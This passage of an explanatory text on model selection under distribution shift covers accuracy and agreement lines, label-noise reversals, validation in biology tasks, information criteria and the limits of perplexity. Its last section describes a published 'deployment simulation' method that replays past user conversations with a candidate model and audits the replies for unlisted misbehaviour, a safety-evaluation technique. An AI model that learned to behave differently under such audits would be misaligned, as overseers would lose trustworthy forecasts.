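Now let the shift change $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$ and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1. Substituting these gives

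$$\Phi^{-1}(acc_{dep}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(acc_{tr}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

The first term is the same straight line for every classifier, and the second is a classifier's deviation from that line. If $\Delta$ is unrelated to the training data, $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.01 with 10,000 coordinates, so all the classifiers stay close to the line.

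The deviations matter if some classifiers rely more than others on whatever the shift changes. For example, natural images vary a lot in some directions and little in others. Noise of equal strength in every direction most harms classifiers that use the directions with little variation. When Miller and colleagues added such noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the pictures.

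### Checking the line without labels

Drawing the accuracy line requires labels for the shifted data, and anyone who has enough of those can rank the models directly. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a check that needs only unlabelled inputs. It uses the *agreement* of two networks, which is the share of inputs to which they give the same answer, right or wrong. The procedure has five steps:

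1. Train several networks on the same data, or save copies of one network at different points in its training.
2. Measure the agreement of each pair on in-distribution test inputs and on unlabelled deployment inputs.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a line.
4. If the points lie close to the line, assume that the accuracies also lie on a line, and choose the network with the highest in-distribution accuracy.
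5. To estimate a network's deployment accuracy, apply the slope and intercept of the agreement line to its in-distribution accuracy.

Agreement between models had a linear relationship before and after the shift in the same cases where accuracy did. For the satellite images, $R^2$ was 0.998 for accuracy and 0.995 for agreement. For the tissue images, it was 0.263 for accuracy and 0.226 for agreement.

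The slopes and intercepts usually matched too, but not always. On CIFAR-10.2, the accuracy line has slope 0.768 and intercept −0.287, so a network with 95% accuracy on the original test set should get about 84%. The agreement line has slope 0.839 and intercept −0.226, which gives about 88% for the same network.

Step 5 can't change the ranking, because a rising line keeps the networks in order. A more elaborate version also uses each network's agreements on the deployment inputs, so it can reorder them. Its average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points on the shifts where the linear relationship held, and about 5 points on the tissue and wildlife images, where it didn't.

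Nobody has shown that the check must work. If someone reverses the deployment labels in a two-class problem, as Ben-David and colleagues did, the networks agree with each other as often as before, but an accuracy of $a$ becomes $1-a$, and the slope of the accuracy line changes sign. Anyone relying on the check would then choose the worst network. Baek and colleagues don't claim that the regularity is universal. The matching slopes and intercepts seem specific to neural networks, since the other kinds of model they tried lacked them.

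### Noisy labels can reverse the ranking

In-distribution accuracy can also rank models in the wrong order after a shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) used satellite images in which the region of the world was a clue to the correct label. They added label noise to the training images with a probability of 0.5 and trained more than 400 networks. Among the networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted test images. The correlation was positive without label noise, and positive but weaker for networks that were trained on noisy labels but did not fully memorise them.

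Memorising wrong labels explains the reversal. Only some features of an input determine its correct label, and the rest are called *nuisance features*. A classifier can't use the relevant features to reproduce a wrong label, so it has to put weight on nuisance features. These weights may do little harm in-distribution, but they make the classifier vulnerable to a shift in the nuisance features.

For example, a classifier gives a case a score of 1, where any positive score is correct, and puts a weight of 0.1 on each of $k$ nuisance features. The shift moves each feature against its weight by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so the score falls by $0.05k$ on average. The classifier then gets the case wrong about 6% of the time with 10 such features, half the time with 20, and almost always with 100.

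Sanyal and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. Under their conditions, the shift causes an error with probability at least $1-e^{-\Gamma}$, where

$$\Gamma = \frac{k(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

Here $\tau$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest sizes of the nuisance weights, $\gamma$ is the average shift against them, $\sigma$ is the spread of the shift and $C$ is the classifier's highest score. In the example with 100 features, $\Gamma = 8$ and the bound is 99.97%.

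The theorem concerns the error of a single classifier, so the evidence that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are negatively correlated across classifiers comes from experiments. In one simulation, only one of the 300 features was relevant and 20% of the labels were wrong. As the training sample grew, in-distribution accuracy rose and out-of-distribution accuracy fell, because a larger sample contains more wrong labels to memorise. The correlation was negative when the average shift pointed against the classifier's weights, and it gradually became positive as the angle between them approached 90 degrees.

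The reversal in the satellite experiment required both a high label-noise rate, one half, and the regional clue. The experiment shows that a reversal can happen with realistic images, but not that reversals are common. Sanyal and colleagues cite two earlier studies of many data sets, by Florian Wenzel and colleagues and by Damien Teney and colleagues, that suggested the positive relation holds in most cases but not all.

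### Are the usual test shifts too mild?

The near-perfect lines come from a particular collection of shifts, which may leave out the kinds that reverse rankings. If nearly all training photographs of cows show grass, a classifier can do well by recognising grass, until it is tested on cows on a beach. According to *Spawrious* (2023), several standard benchmarks don't reverse such a correlation at test time. In the satellite benchmark, labels occur in different proportions inside and outside Africa, but the test images differ from the training images mainly in being several years newer. A high $R^2$ there is evidence that in-distribution scores predict performance on newer images, but much weaker evidence that they predict performance when a shortcut stops working.

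Benchmarks meant to be out-of-distribution may not be so for large models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated, and that CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, does well on them without further training. This may be because its training data already included similar images.

An average over the shifted data can also hide a reversal in the ranking. Suppose 90% of the test cases are ordinary and a shortcut fails in the other 10%.

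| | Ordinary cases | Shortcut fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 94% | 50% | 89.6% |
| Model 2 | 91% | 65% | 88.4% |

If Model 1 also leads in-distribution, the averages suggest that the ranking held, even though Model 2 is 15 points better on the cases where the shortcut fails. Scoring each group separately would reveal the gap, but only if someone has identified the groups. The satellite benchmark partly avoids this problem by using accuracy in the worst region.

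### Molecules, proteins and drugs

Biologists often want predictions about molecules unlike any they have measured. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, tested whether ordinary validation picks good models for that purpose. For each task they trained 48 plain neural networks with different learning rates, sizes and amounts of regularisation (which discourages overfitting). They repeated this 20 or 30 times with new configurations each time. They measured *rank transfer*, the rank correlation between the networks' losses on validation data and on deployment data.

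| Task | Deployment data | Rank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Two properties of drug-like molecules | Random splits or new core structures | 0.44 to 0.77 |
| Response of cancer cells to drugs | New drugs | 0.19 |
| Amylase, an enzyme | Mutations at different positions | 0.01 |
| Hydrophobic Core, a protein task | Variants fitter than any in training | −0.10 |

One of the molecular tests was meant to make validation fail. Its validation molecules resembled the training molecules, while the deployment molecules all had new core structures. Rank transfer was still 0.72, so new core structures alone didn't disrupt the ranking.

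In the Hydrophobic Core task, even the fittest training variant was less fit than every deployment variant. Networks therefore had to extrapolate, and validation data from the training range couldn't measure how well they did so. Compared with the networks that validation selected, those that did best in deployment typically had twice the learning rate, four times the width and less regularisation. Trying 48 configurations instead of 8 improved deployment results on tasks where validation rankings carried over to deployment, but not on this one.

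Nagarsekar and colleagues hoped that properties of the trained network could replace validation where validation failed. A network is in a *flat minimum* if small changes to its parameters barely raise the training loss, and researchers have long associated flatness with good performance on new data. One measure of flatness is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Nagarsekar's team also introduced a signal that takes less compute, based on the average squared activity of the network's units. Each rule below picks the network with the lowest value of its measure. The figures are median squared errors in deployment, and the two tasks use different scales.

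| Selection rule | Lipophilicity, new core structures | Hydrophobic Core |
|---|---|---|
| Best in hindsight | 0.477 | 20.58 |
| Validation loss | 0.495 | 22.92 |
| Activity signal | 0.506 | 22.81 |
| Validation and activity ranks added | 0.478 | 23.49 |
| Largest curvature | 0.521 | 25.33 |
| Random choice | 0.535 | 23.05 |

On Hydrophobic Core, choosing a network by validation was barely better than choosing at random, and choosing the flattest network was worse than random. When the researchers held the architecture fixed, networks in sharper minima did better on this task. Adding the activity signal to validation gave a significant but tiny improvement on the lipophilicity task, where validation picked the same network with or without the signal in nearly half of the runs. Adding it made selection significantly worse on Hydrophobic Core, where validation alone was weakest.

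On Amylase, the activity signal beat validation in all 20 repetitions by choosing networks with lower error, but the networks it typically chose were useless for finding the best variants. In these *collapsed* networks, 99.8% of the units had stopped responding to any input, and the predictions were almost the same for every variant. Their squared error was about 1.15, the same as always predicting the training average, compared with 2.54 for the network that validation chose.

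Nagarsekar and colleagues then excluded networks in which more than half of the units were inactive. On Amylase, this typically left only 11 of the 48 networks, and the signal's advantage was no longer significant. Rank transfer had been −0.75 before the exclusion because collapsed networks did badly in validation and well in deployment. The 0.01 in the table therefore covers only the few networks left by a rule that the researchers added after seeing the result. The Hydrophobic Core result is stronger evidence, since about 34 networks remained and the harm from the activity signal was significant with or without the exclusion. All the networks were small and trained from scratch, so large pretrained biological models may behave differently.

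### A small gap is not a low loss

The activity signal did predict something. On the molecular tasks it was positively correlated with the *generalisation gap*, the amount by which deployment loss exceeds training loss. But

$$\text{deployment loss} = \text{training loss} + \text{gap}.$$

A network with a training loss of 0.1 and a gap of 0.3 has a deployment loss of 0.4. Another with a training loss of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1 has a deployment loss of 0.6. Ranking the networks by gap alone would favor the second, which is worse, even if the gap were measured perfectly. Collapsed networks are an extreme case, since a network that has learned nothing from the training data does no worse on new data. AIC avoids this error because it adds its estimate of the gap to the training loss, although that estimate applies only to fresh data from the same source.

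In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) compared many such signals, including AIC and TIC, on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on distorted pictures. They used each signal to choose the network expected to have the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the distorted pictures. They scored each choice from 0 (the smallest gap available) to 1 (the largest).

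| Signal | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A flatness measure scaled to the size of the weights | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 |
| Sensitivity of the loss to small changes in the input | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 |
| Validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 |
| Validation loss | 0.435 | 0.302–0.573 |

Flatness did well here, but its interval overlaps with that of validation accuracy. The researchers also kept only networks with an average training loss of at most 0.01, a filter they hadn't fixed in advance. A network that misclassifies a picture gives the correct label a probability of at most ½, so its loss on that picture is at least 0.69. These networks can therefore misclassify no more than about 1.4% of their training pictures. Because their training accuracies are so similar, ranking them by smallest gap is probably almost the same as ranking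 them by highest shifted accuracy. Without such a filter, the two rankings can differ widely, and Nakai and colleagues warn that a small gap can go with low accuracy on both kinds of data.

Their results also show that a signal with a good average correlation can fail for the one setting an engineer is trying to choose. For one architecture, many signals ordered networks fairly reliably when only the strength of regularisation differed, but many did no better than chance when only the learning rate differed.

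### Economic models and flexible predictors

Economists have their own version of this comparison, between theories with few parameters and flexible machine-learning methods. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, used experiments in which people valued lotteries. Someone might, for instance, consider a 50% chance of \$100 to be worth \$40 for certain. In *expected utility* theory, the sure amount $c$ satisfies

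$$u(c) = p\,u(a) + (1-p)\,u(b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the prizes, $p$ is the probability of $a$, and $u$ describes how much the person values money. *Cumulative prospect theory* also lets people give too much or too little weight to some probabilities. The flexible methods were random forests, which average the answers given to similar lotteries, and kernel regression.

When the training and test data were from the same group of people, the flexible methods predicted slightly better for most groups. The researchers then fitted each method to some groups and tested it on others. They divided each error by the lowest error any method achieved when fitted directly to the new group. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for random forests. Both ranges start at 1.02, so the forests' disadvantage was in the groups where they transferred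 worst.

The difference seems to come from changes in the lotteries, which are the inputs, rather than from the forests having learned quirks of particular people. When Andrews and colleagues compared only groups that had seen the *same* lotteries, the ranges for all the methods were almost identical. A random forest's prediction is an average of answers in its training data, so if nobody in those data valued a lottery at more than \$100, the forest can't predict \$600 for a lottery between \$500 and \$1,000, whereas a formula for $u$ can. The formula may still be wrong at those prizes, so its better record supports this theory for these lotteries, not simple models in general.

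### When to expect the ranking to hold

A model keeps its lead after a shift if the lead, multiplied by the slope of the line, is larger than any advantage its rival gains from the two models' deviations from that line. Large differences in quality therefore help, but they don't guarantee that the ranking will hold. Nagarsekar and colleagues found that rank transfer varied from 0.77 to −0.10 across tasks, even though they drew their networks from the same range of configurations for every task.

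The size of the drop in accuracy is also a poor guide to whether the ranking will hold. On CIFAR-10.2, a typical network's accuracy falls from 95% to 84%, but the ranking hardly changes. The ranking depends more on whether the shift affects something on which the candidates differ. The clearest evidence comes from the experiments that changed one factor at a time: the pattern of the added noise, the wrong labels or the set of lotteries. In each case, when the researchers removed the factor to which some models were more vulnerable than others, performance after the shift became more predictable or more alike across methods.

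Someone choosing a model can look for such a factor in advance. If the model will have to predict values beyond the training range, as with the fitter proteins, holding out the fittest variants in the training data would at least test extrapolation over a shorter distance. If the labels are noisy, a hold-out with different nuisance features, such as images from another region, would give a more informative comparison between networks that memorised the labels and networks whose training stopped earlier. Any low error is also worth comparing with that of a constant prediction, which would have exposed the collapsed networks on Amylase.

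## Likelihood as a way to rank language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one), so anyone who can read those probabilities can compute its log score on a text. Engineers normally compute it on text they kept out of training. AIC and BIC were meant to remove the need for separate test data, but both rest on assumptions that don't hold for neural networks.

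### Why AIC and BIC don't suit neural networks

Both criteria treat the log-likelihood as a peak that curves downwards in every direction. A very small network shows how this fails. It multiplies an input $x$ by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, so it predicts an output of $abx$, with normal noise of variance 1. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves every prediction unchanged. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the curvature matrix at the best fit is

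$$J = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has a determinant of $a^2b^2 - (ab)^2 = 0$. It has no inverse, so the trace $\mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}K)$ behind AIC doesn't exist, and the term $\log|J|$ that BIC drops as harmless is infinite.

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) calls such models *singular*. Singular models include neural networks, mixtures of normal distributions, and most other models with hidden layers or hidden variables.

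The derivations of AIC and BIC also assume that the model's parameters maximise the likelihood. Engineers usually stop training a large network after a set amount of data, and they often add a penalty on large weights. They may later train it to give good answers instead of to match text. The final parameters then don't maximise the likelihood of any data set.

Counting parameters can also badly overstate a network's complexity. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained networks of 0.7 and 8 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each, without repeating any text. The larger network's log score on held-out text was higher by 0.49 per token. For the extra 7.3 billion parameters, AIC would subtract 0.15 per token, but BIC would subtract

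$$\frac{7.3}{2}\times\frac{\log(50\text{ billion})}{50} \approx 1.8.$$

BIC would therefore favour the smaller network by a wide margin, assuming that the lead on training text was similar.

### Watanabe's criteria

Watanabe's theory replaces the parameter count with a measure of how many parameter settings are nearly as good as the best one. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the total prior probability of the settings whose KL divergence is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $V(\varepsilon)$ shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*.

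With $n$ observations, the settings that contribute most to the marginal likelihood are those within about $1/n$ of the minimum. Their prior probability is about $n^{-\lambda}$, so

$$-\log p(\mathbf y) \approx -\ell(\theta^*) + \lambda\log n.$$

In an ordinary model with $P$ parameters, $\lambda = P/2$, which gives BIC. In the small network, the data determine only the product $ab$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ even though the network has two parameters. One of Watanabe's examples has three parameters and $\lambda = 3/4$, half the $3/2$ used in BIC.

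The coefficient depends on the unknown data-generating process, so Watanabe proposed a way to avoid computing it. The *widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (WBIC) averages the loss over a flattened posterior, in which the likelihood has the exponent $\beta = 1/\log n$:

$$WBIC = E_\beta[-\ell(\theta)].$$

With a million observations, $\beta$ is about 0.07. The average loss under this posterior exceeds the minimum by about $\lambda/\beta$, which equals $\lambda\log n$. One round of sampling therefore gives the whole criterion. (Watanabe leaves out the conventional factor of 2.)

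Watanabe's counterpart to AIC is the *widely applicable information criterion* (WAIC). On the same scale,

$$WAIC = -\sum_i \log E_{post}[p(y_i|\theta)] + \sum_i Var_{post}[\log p(y_i|\theta)],$$

where both averages are over the ordinary posterior. The variances replace AIC's parameter count. In an ordinary model they add up to about $\mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}K)$, Takeuchi's penalty. In the small network, moving along the curve where $ab$ is constant changes no prediction and adds no variance, so the penalty is about 1 instead of 2.

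Using WBIC instead of BIC can change a ranking when two candidates are nearly tied. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) compared two causal diagrams at an ordinary parameter value and at a singular one. Every criterion clearly ranked the same diagram first at the ordinary value. At the singular value, where the diagrams were almost equivalent, WBIC scored them as tied, while BIC scored the one with fewer connections slightly better.

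The theory has a gap where language models need it most. Let $f$ be the log score lost on one observation by using $\theta$ instead of the best distribution in the family. Watanabe's proofs require that, near the minimum,

$$E_g[f] \ge c\,E_g[f^2]$$

for some positive constant $c$. Watanabe notes that this holds if the model is correct or not singular, but can fail if it is both wrong and singular, as language models are. The earlier coin models with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 show what failure looks like. If the coin is fair, switching between them costs nothing on average but changes the log score on every toss, so the left side is zero and the right side is positive.

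### The learning coefficient of a language model

Sampling the whole posterior of a network with billions of parameters is impractical, and training seldom reaches the best possible setting. Edmund Lau and colleagues therefore defined a *local* learning coefficient, which counts only the nearly equivalent settings around the trained parameters $\hat\theta$. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the usual estimate for a language model:

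$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\{E[L_n(\theta)] - L_n(\hat\theta)\},$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss. The expectation is over random settings drawn with a density proportional to

$$\exp\{-n\beta L_n(\theta) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2\}.$$

The second term in the exponent keeps the draws close to the trained network. The estimate is high if small changes to the parameters raise the loss quickly in many directions.

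Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, report that other teams have applied this method and related ones to the open Pythia models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, and to a reward model with 9 billion. Ji, Wang and Sun doubt that the estimates at this scale measure the quantity defined in the theory. With standard settings, the random draws move each weight by several times its size and change the model's predictions. If $\gamma$ is large enough to prevent this, the result depends almost entirely on $\gamma$.

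Their formula for a loss shaped like a parabola shows the dependence on settings. A direction with curvature $\mu$ contributes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\tau r^2\mu}{1+\tau r^2\mu},$$

where $\tau$ is the weight on the loss and $r$ is the typical distance that the draws may move. If $\tau r^2\mu = 1$, the direction counts as 0.25. Tripling $r$ raises this to 0.45, although the network is the same.

Ji and colleagues measured the curvature of the 144 components of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model at 154 points in training, keeping their draws within a region where predictions barely change. They tested whether a component's curvature changes when its role in matching brackets changes. The correlation was 0.51, mostly because of a trend shared by the whole model. This is evidence about how a model develops, but it doesn't show which of two models predicts better. To rank models, someone would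 have to add $\hat\lambda\log n$ to each model's total training loss and check the ranking against held-out text, which is usually plentiful and gives the ranking directly.

### Perplexity and bits per byte

*Perplexity* is the usual way to report a language model's log score. For a text of $T$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big\{-\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^T \log p(t_i|t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big\}.$$

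A model that always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10. A lower perplexity is better. Lu and Liu's two networks had perplexities of 14.9 and 9.1, and the logarithm of their ratio is the lead of 0.49.

On the same tokens, perplexity ranks models exactly as the average log score does. But models often use different *tokenizers*, the programs that cut text into tokens. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens leaves fewer predictions to make, and each one is harder. Suppose two models read the same million bytes of text:

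| | Tokens | Perplexity | Bits per token | Total bits | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250,000 | 12 | 3.58 | 896,000 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 200,000 | 16 | 4.00 | 800,000 | 0.80 |

Model A has the lower perplexity, but Model B gives the text as a whole a much higher probability. *Bits per byte* corrects for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

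$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}\times\log_2(\text{perplexity}).$$

The standard calculation still slightly understates the probability of a text, because a tokenizer could split the same text in several ways and the calculation counts only one of them.

### Comparing two models on the same documents

To judge whether one model's lead over another could be due to chance, we can take the difference between their log scores on each document and divide the average difference by its standard error. This ratio is the $z$ statistic of Vuong's test. It is easier to interpret here because neither model learned from the test documents, so there is no excess fit to subtract, and the result applies to the two trained models rather than the model families they belong to.

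The formula assumes that the documents are independent. Suppose 10,000 documents come from 500 websites, 20 from each, and the differences within a website have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average difference is then larger than the formula implies by a factor of

$$1 + (20-1)\times0.2 = 4.8.$$

The sample is equivalent to about 2,100 independent documents, so a reported $z$ of 3 should be about 1.4, which is not significant. Exact copies also inflate $z$, which doubles if every document appears four times. A simple remedy is to remove copies, average the differences within each website and compute $z$ from the 500 averages. Treating single tokens as independent would inflate $z$ even more, since the tokens in a document share a topic and an author.

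### Confident models and hidden mistakes

A significant lead in log score still may not be a lead at the task someone cares about. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved a result of this kind for copying strings of zeros and ones. Their conditions are:

- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the standard design for language models, with a common type of position encoding.
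- It always outputs the symbol it considers most probable.
- There is an infinite string of which it copies every opening stretch correctly, giving each correct bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is below ½.
- The probabilities it gives never fall below some tiny positive limit.

Then, for every long enough stretch of that string, there is another string that the model copies wrongly with a log-perplexity barely above $-\log(1-\gamma)$, which is zero if the model is certain of the first string.

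The proof flips one bit of the long string. An earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues implies that such a small change to a long input hardly affects this kind of model's output, so the model reproduces the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. That bit gets a low log score, but perplexity depends on the average over all the bits. If the bit's log score is −20 and the string has 2,000 bits, it lowers the average log score by only 0.01.

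This would happen with almost any score that averages over tokens. The theorem proves that such strings exist but doesn't show that they are common. In tests, a small Transformer trained on copying behaved as predicted. Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model from Google, did too, but less clearly.

Perplexity can also prefer a less accurate model because it penalises overconfidence. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with an accuracy of $a$ and always gives its chosen answer a probability of $1-\gamma$. Its log-perplexity is

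$$-a\log(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\log\gamma.$$

A model with 80% accuracy and 80% confidence has an average log loss of 0.50. A model with 85% accuracy and 99% confidence has a loss of 0.70, so it ranks lower despite being more accurate. It would need 89.3% accuracy to match the first model's score. A proper score is supposed to penalize overconfidence in this way, which is useful to anyone who relies on the probabilities. Someone who sees only the chosen answers would be better off with the second model.

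To see how often this matters, Veličković and colleagues then trained a Transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, saving it every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of similar length, the correlation between log-perplexity and an accuracy score was −0.94, so checkpoints with lower perplexity tended to give better answers. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the checkpoint with the best answers had one of the worst perplexities. The experiment covers only a single small network on an artificial task, but it shows that a shift in the data can reverse the ranking even when perplexity and accuracy are measured on the same shifted data.

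### Similar perplexity, different task scores

Post-training also weakens the link, because reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers without making it better at predicting other people's text. For *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models, mostly with 1 or 4 billion parameters, in up to four stages: general text, mathematical text, worked solutions, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Among the models that had gone through the later stages, the correlation between validation perplexity and accuracy was close to zero on every task.

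Scores from a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model, which graded the models' own answers, did better. Their correlation with accuracy was about 0.62 to 0.84 on most tasks, but low on one test of common sense. The reward model had an advantage because it graded answers to the same questions the researchers used to measure accuracy.

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, found large differences in accuracy between models with nearly equal perplexity. They continued training existing models on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, either alone or with 20% English mixed in. For Llama 2 13B in Basque, the version with English had a validation perplexity of 2.82 and an accuracy of 42.5% on Basque multiple-choice questions, while the Basque-only version had a perplexity of 2.79 and an accuracy of 35.2%.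 Across six such comparisons, each version had the lower perplexity three times, but the version with English always had the higher accuracy.

The questions came with a few solved examples, from which a model has to infer what to do. To test this skill without Basque, Elhady and colleagues used puzzles such as picking the largest of three numbers, with only examples as instructions. The 13B version with English solved 47.8% of the puzzles, and the one without solved 29.4%. Training on Basque alone had apparently damaged the skill, and ordinary Basque text contains little that would reveal the damage.

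The log score did reveal the difference between these models when it was computed on the answer labels instead of the validation text, which was the wrong distribution for comparing them. In the 7B model trained without English, the perplexity of the labels rose sharply within the first few training steps, long before the gap in accuracy appeared.

Long documents give a similar result. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in four design choices, such as whether some layers were limited to the previous 4,096 tokens. All then received the same extra training on long texts. Their scores on HELMET, a test of long-document skills, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The table shows how much of that variation each measure accounts for.

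| Measure | $R^2$ with the HELMET score |
|---|---|
| Loss at the end of the main training | 0.29 |
| Loss at the end of the long-text training | 0.06 |
| Perplexity on held-out text, best of 11 sources | 0.39 |
| Bits per byte on correct answers to 16 short benchmarks | 0.17 |
| Number of unfavourable design choices | 0.67 |

Most tokens are easy to predict from the preceding few sentences. If 1% of them depend on something far back and a model's loss is 1.0 higher on each of those, its average loss rises by only 0.01. Bertsch and colleagues also computed a version of perplexity that counts only tokens requiring distant context, and it agreed closely with the HELMET scores. As with the Basque models, the log score worked once it was averaged over the relevant cases.

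Compression is a milder case. Engineers compress models to make them cheaper to run, either by storing the weights less precisely (*quantization*) or by deleting some of them (*pruning*), and often check the result with perplexity. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and tested it on financial tasks. The original model had a perplexity of 7.22 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

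| Method | Perplexity | Points lost, classification | Points lost, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RTN | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT (pruning) | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda (pruning) | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

Perplexity ranks the six methods correctly for classification. For numerical questions, it puts two of the 15 pairs in the wrong order. It ranks GPTQ ahead of AWQ, which loses far fewer points, and the methods in the other pair differ by 0.4 points. Ye and colleagues are right that perplexity doesn't rank the methods correctly on these questions. It still separates the two methods that did serious damage from the rest, but it is unreliable among methods that hardly changed perplexity.

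### When loss does predict task scores

Perplexity can rank language models much as benchmarks do. Lu and Liu trained 24 networks on the same kind of text, using four network sizes and six amounts of data. Perplexity on held-out text ranged from 21.2 to 6.8, and average accuracy on 15 benchmarks rose from 34.9% to 46.6%. The rank correlation between the two, calculated from their published figures, is 0.99.

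These networks differed widely in quality but shared a design, tokenizer and source of data, whereas Bertsch and colleagues' models had almost equal losses and differed in design. The contrast is partly due to the effect of range seen earlier with image classifiers, where a measure that separates good models from poor ones can fail among models that are nearly tied. It also arises partly because size and training data improve most skills together, while a design choice can harm one skill without affecting the rest.

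Chance also matters more when models are close. Two of Lu and Liu's networks with 3.8 billion parameters differed only in the random seed. Both had a perplexity of 10.3, but their accuracies were 42.9% and 42.2%.

This makes one of the study's rank reversals hard to interpret. Lu and Liu trained 1.7-billion-parameter *students* that learned partly from the predictions of an already trained *teacher*. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher improved the student's held-out perplexity less than the 8-billion-parameter teacher did (3.3% against 4.0%), but improved its accuracy more (4.3% against 2.8%). On a baseline accuracy of 40.1%, the difference in accuracy is about 0.6 points, no larger than the gap between the two seeds. Lu and Liu also chose the best balance between teacher and text separately for each measure, so the perplexity and accuracy results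 may come from different students.

### Text written after training

A held-out text measures prediction only if the model wasn't trained on it. Language models train on much of the public web, so an old test text may be in their training data, perhaps as a copy on another site. A model that has memorised the text gets a better log score than it would on similar new text. Using text written after the *training cutoff*, the date of the newest training data, avoids most of this problem.

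The studies above mostly used older text or text from the training source. Elhady and colleagues split each corpus at random into training and validation text, and Lu and Liu held out part of their training corpus. Ye and colleagues used WikiText, which is years older than the model they compressed. Their rankings are therefore evidence about text like the training data, and don't show whether the same order would hold on later text.

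New text changes two things at once. It removes the benefit of memorisation, but it also contains names and events that no model could have learned about, and a model with an older cutoff has missed more of them. Suppose Model A's training data end in January 2025 and Model B's in January 2026, and the scores in bits per byte are:

| | Text from 2024 | Text from February 2025 | Text from February 2026 |
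|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Model A leads on the 2024 text but trails on the newest text, and the middle column helps to explain why. Model A loses 0.07 between the 2024 text and text from a month after its cutoff, which may be the benefit it got from having seen the older text. It loses another 0.05 over the following year as its knowledge gets older. This assumes that the three texts are equally hard to predict, which a third model with a cutoff before 2024 could help to check.

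Someone choosing a model to use in February 2026 would prefer Model B, whatever explains its lead. But to choose between the two training methods, one would need to know how much of that lead comes from Model B's later cutoff, because retraining Model A on newer data could remove that part.

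## Ranking AI systems on deployment traffic

Text from after the training cutoff is new to a model, but people wrote most of it for each other, not as requests to a model. A chatbot company's record of what its users ask is closer to the deployment distribution. Scoring models on a random sample of those requests requires no density ratios, because each kind of request already appears as often as it does in use.

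A model has no users before its release, so the requests on record went to an older model, and people may ask the new one for different things. Ranking models on recorded requests still requires assuming that next month's requests will resemble last month's, but that is easier to defend than assuming a limit on the slope of an unseen curve.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method of this kind called *deployment simulation*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave:

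1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The part that remains is the *prefix*.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply to each prefix.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
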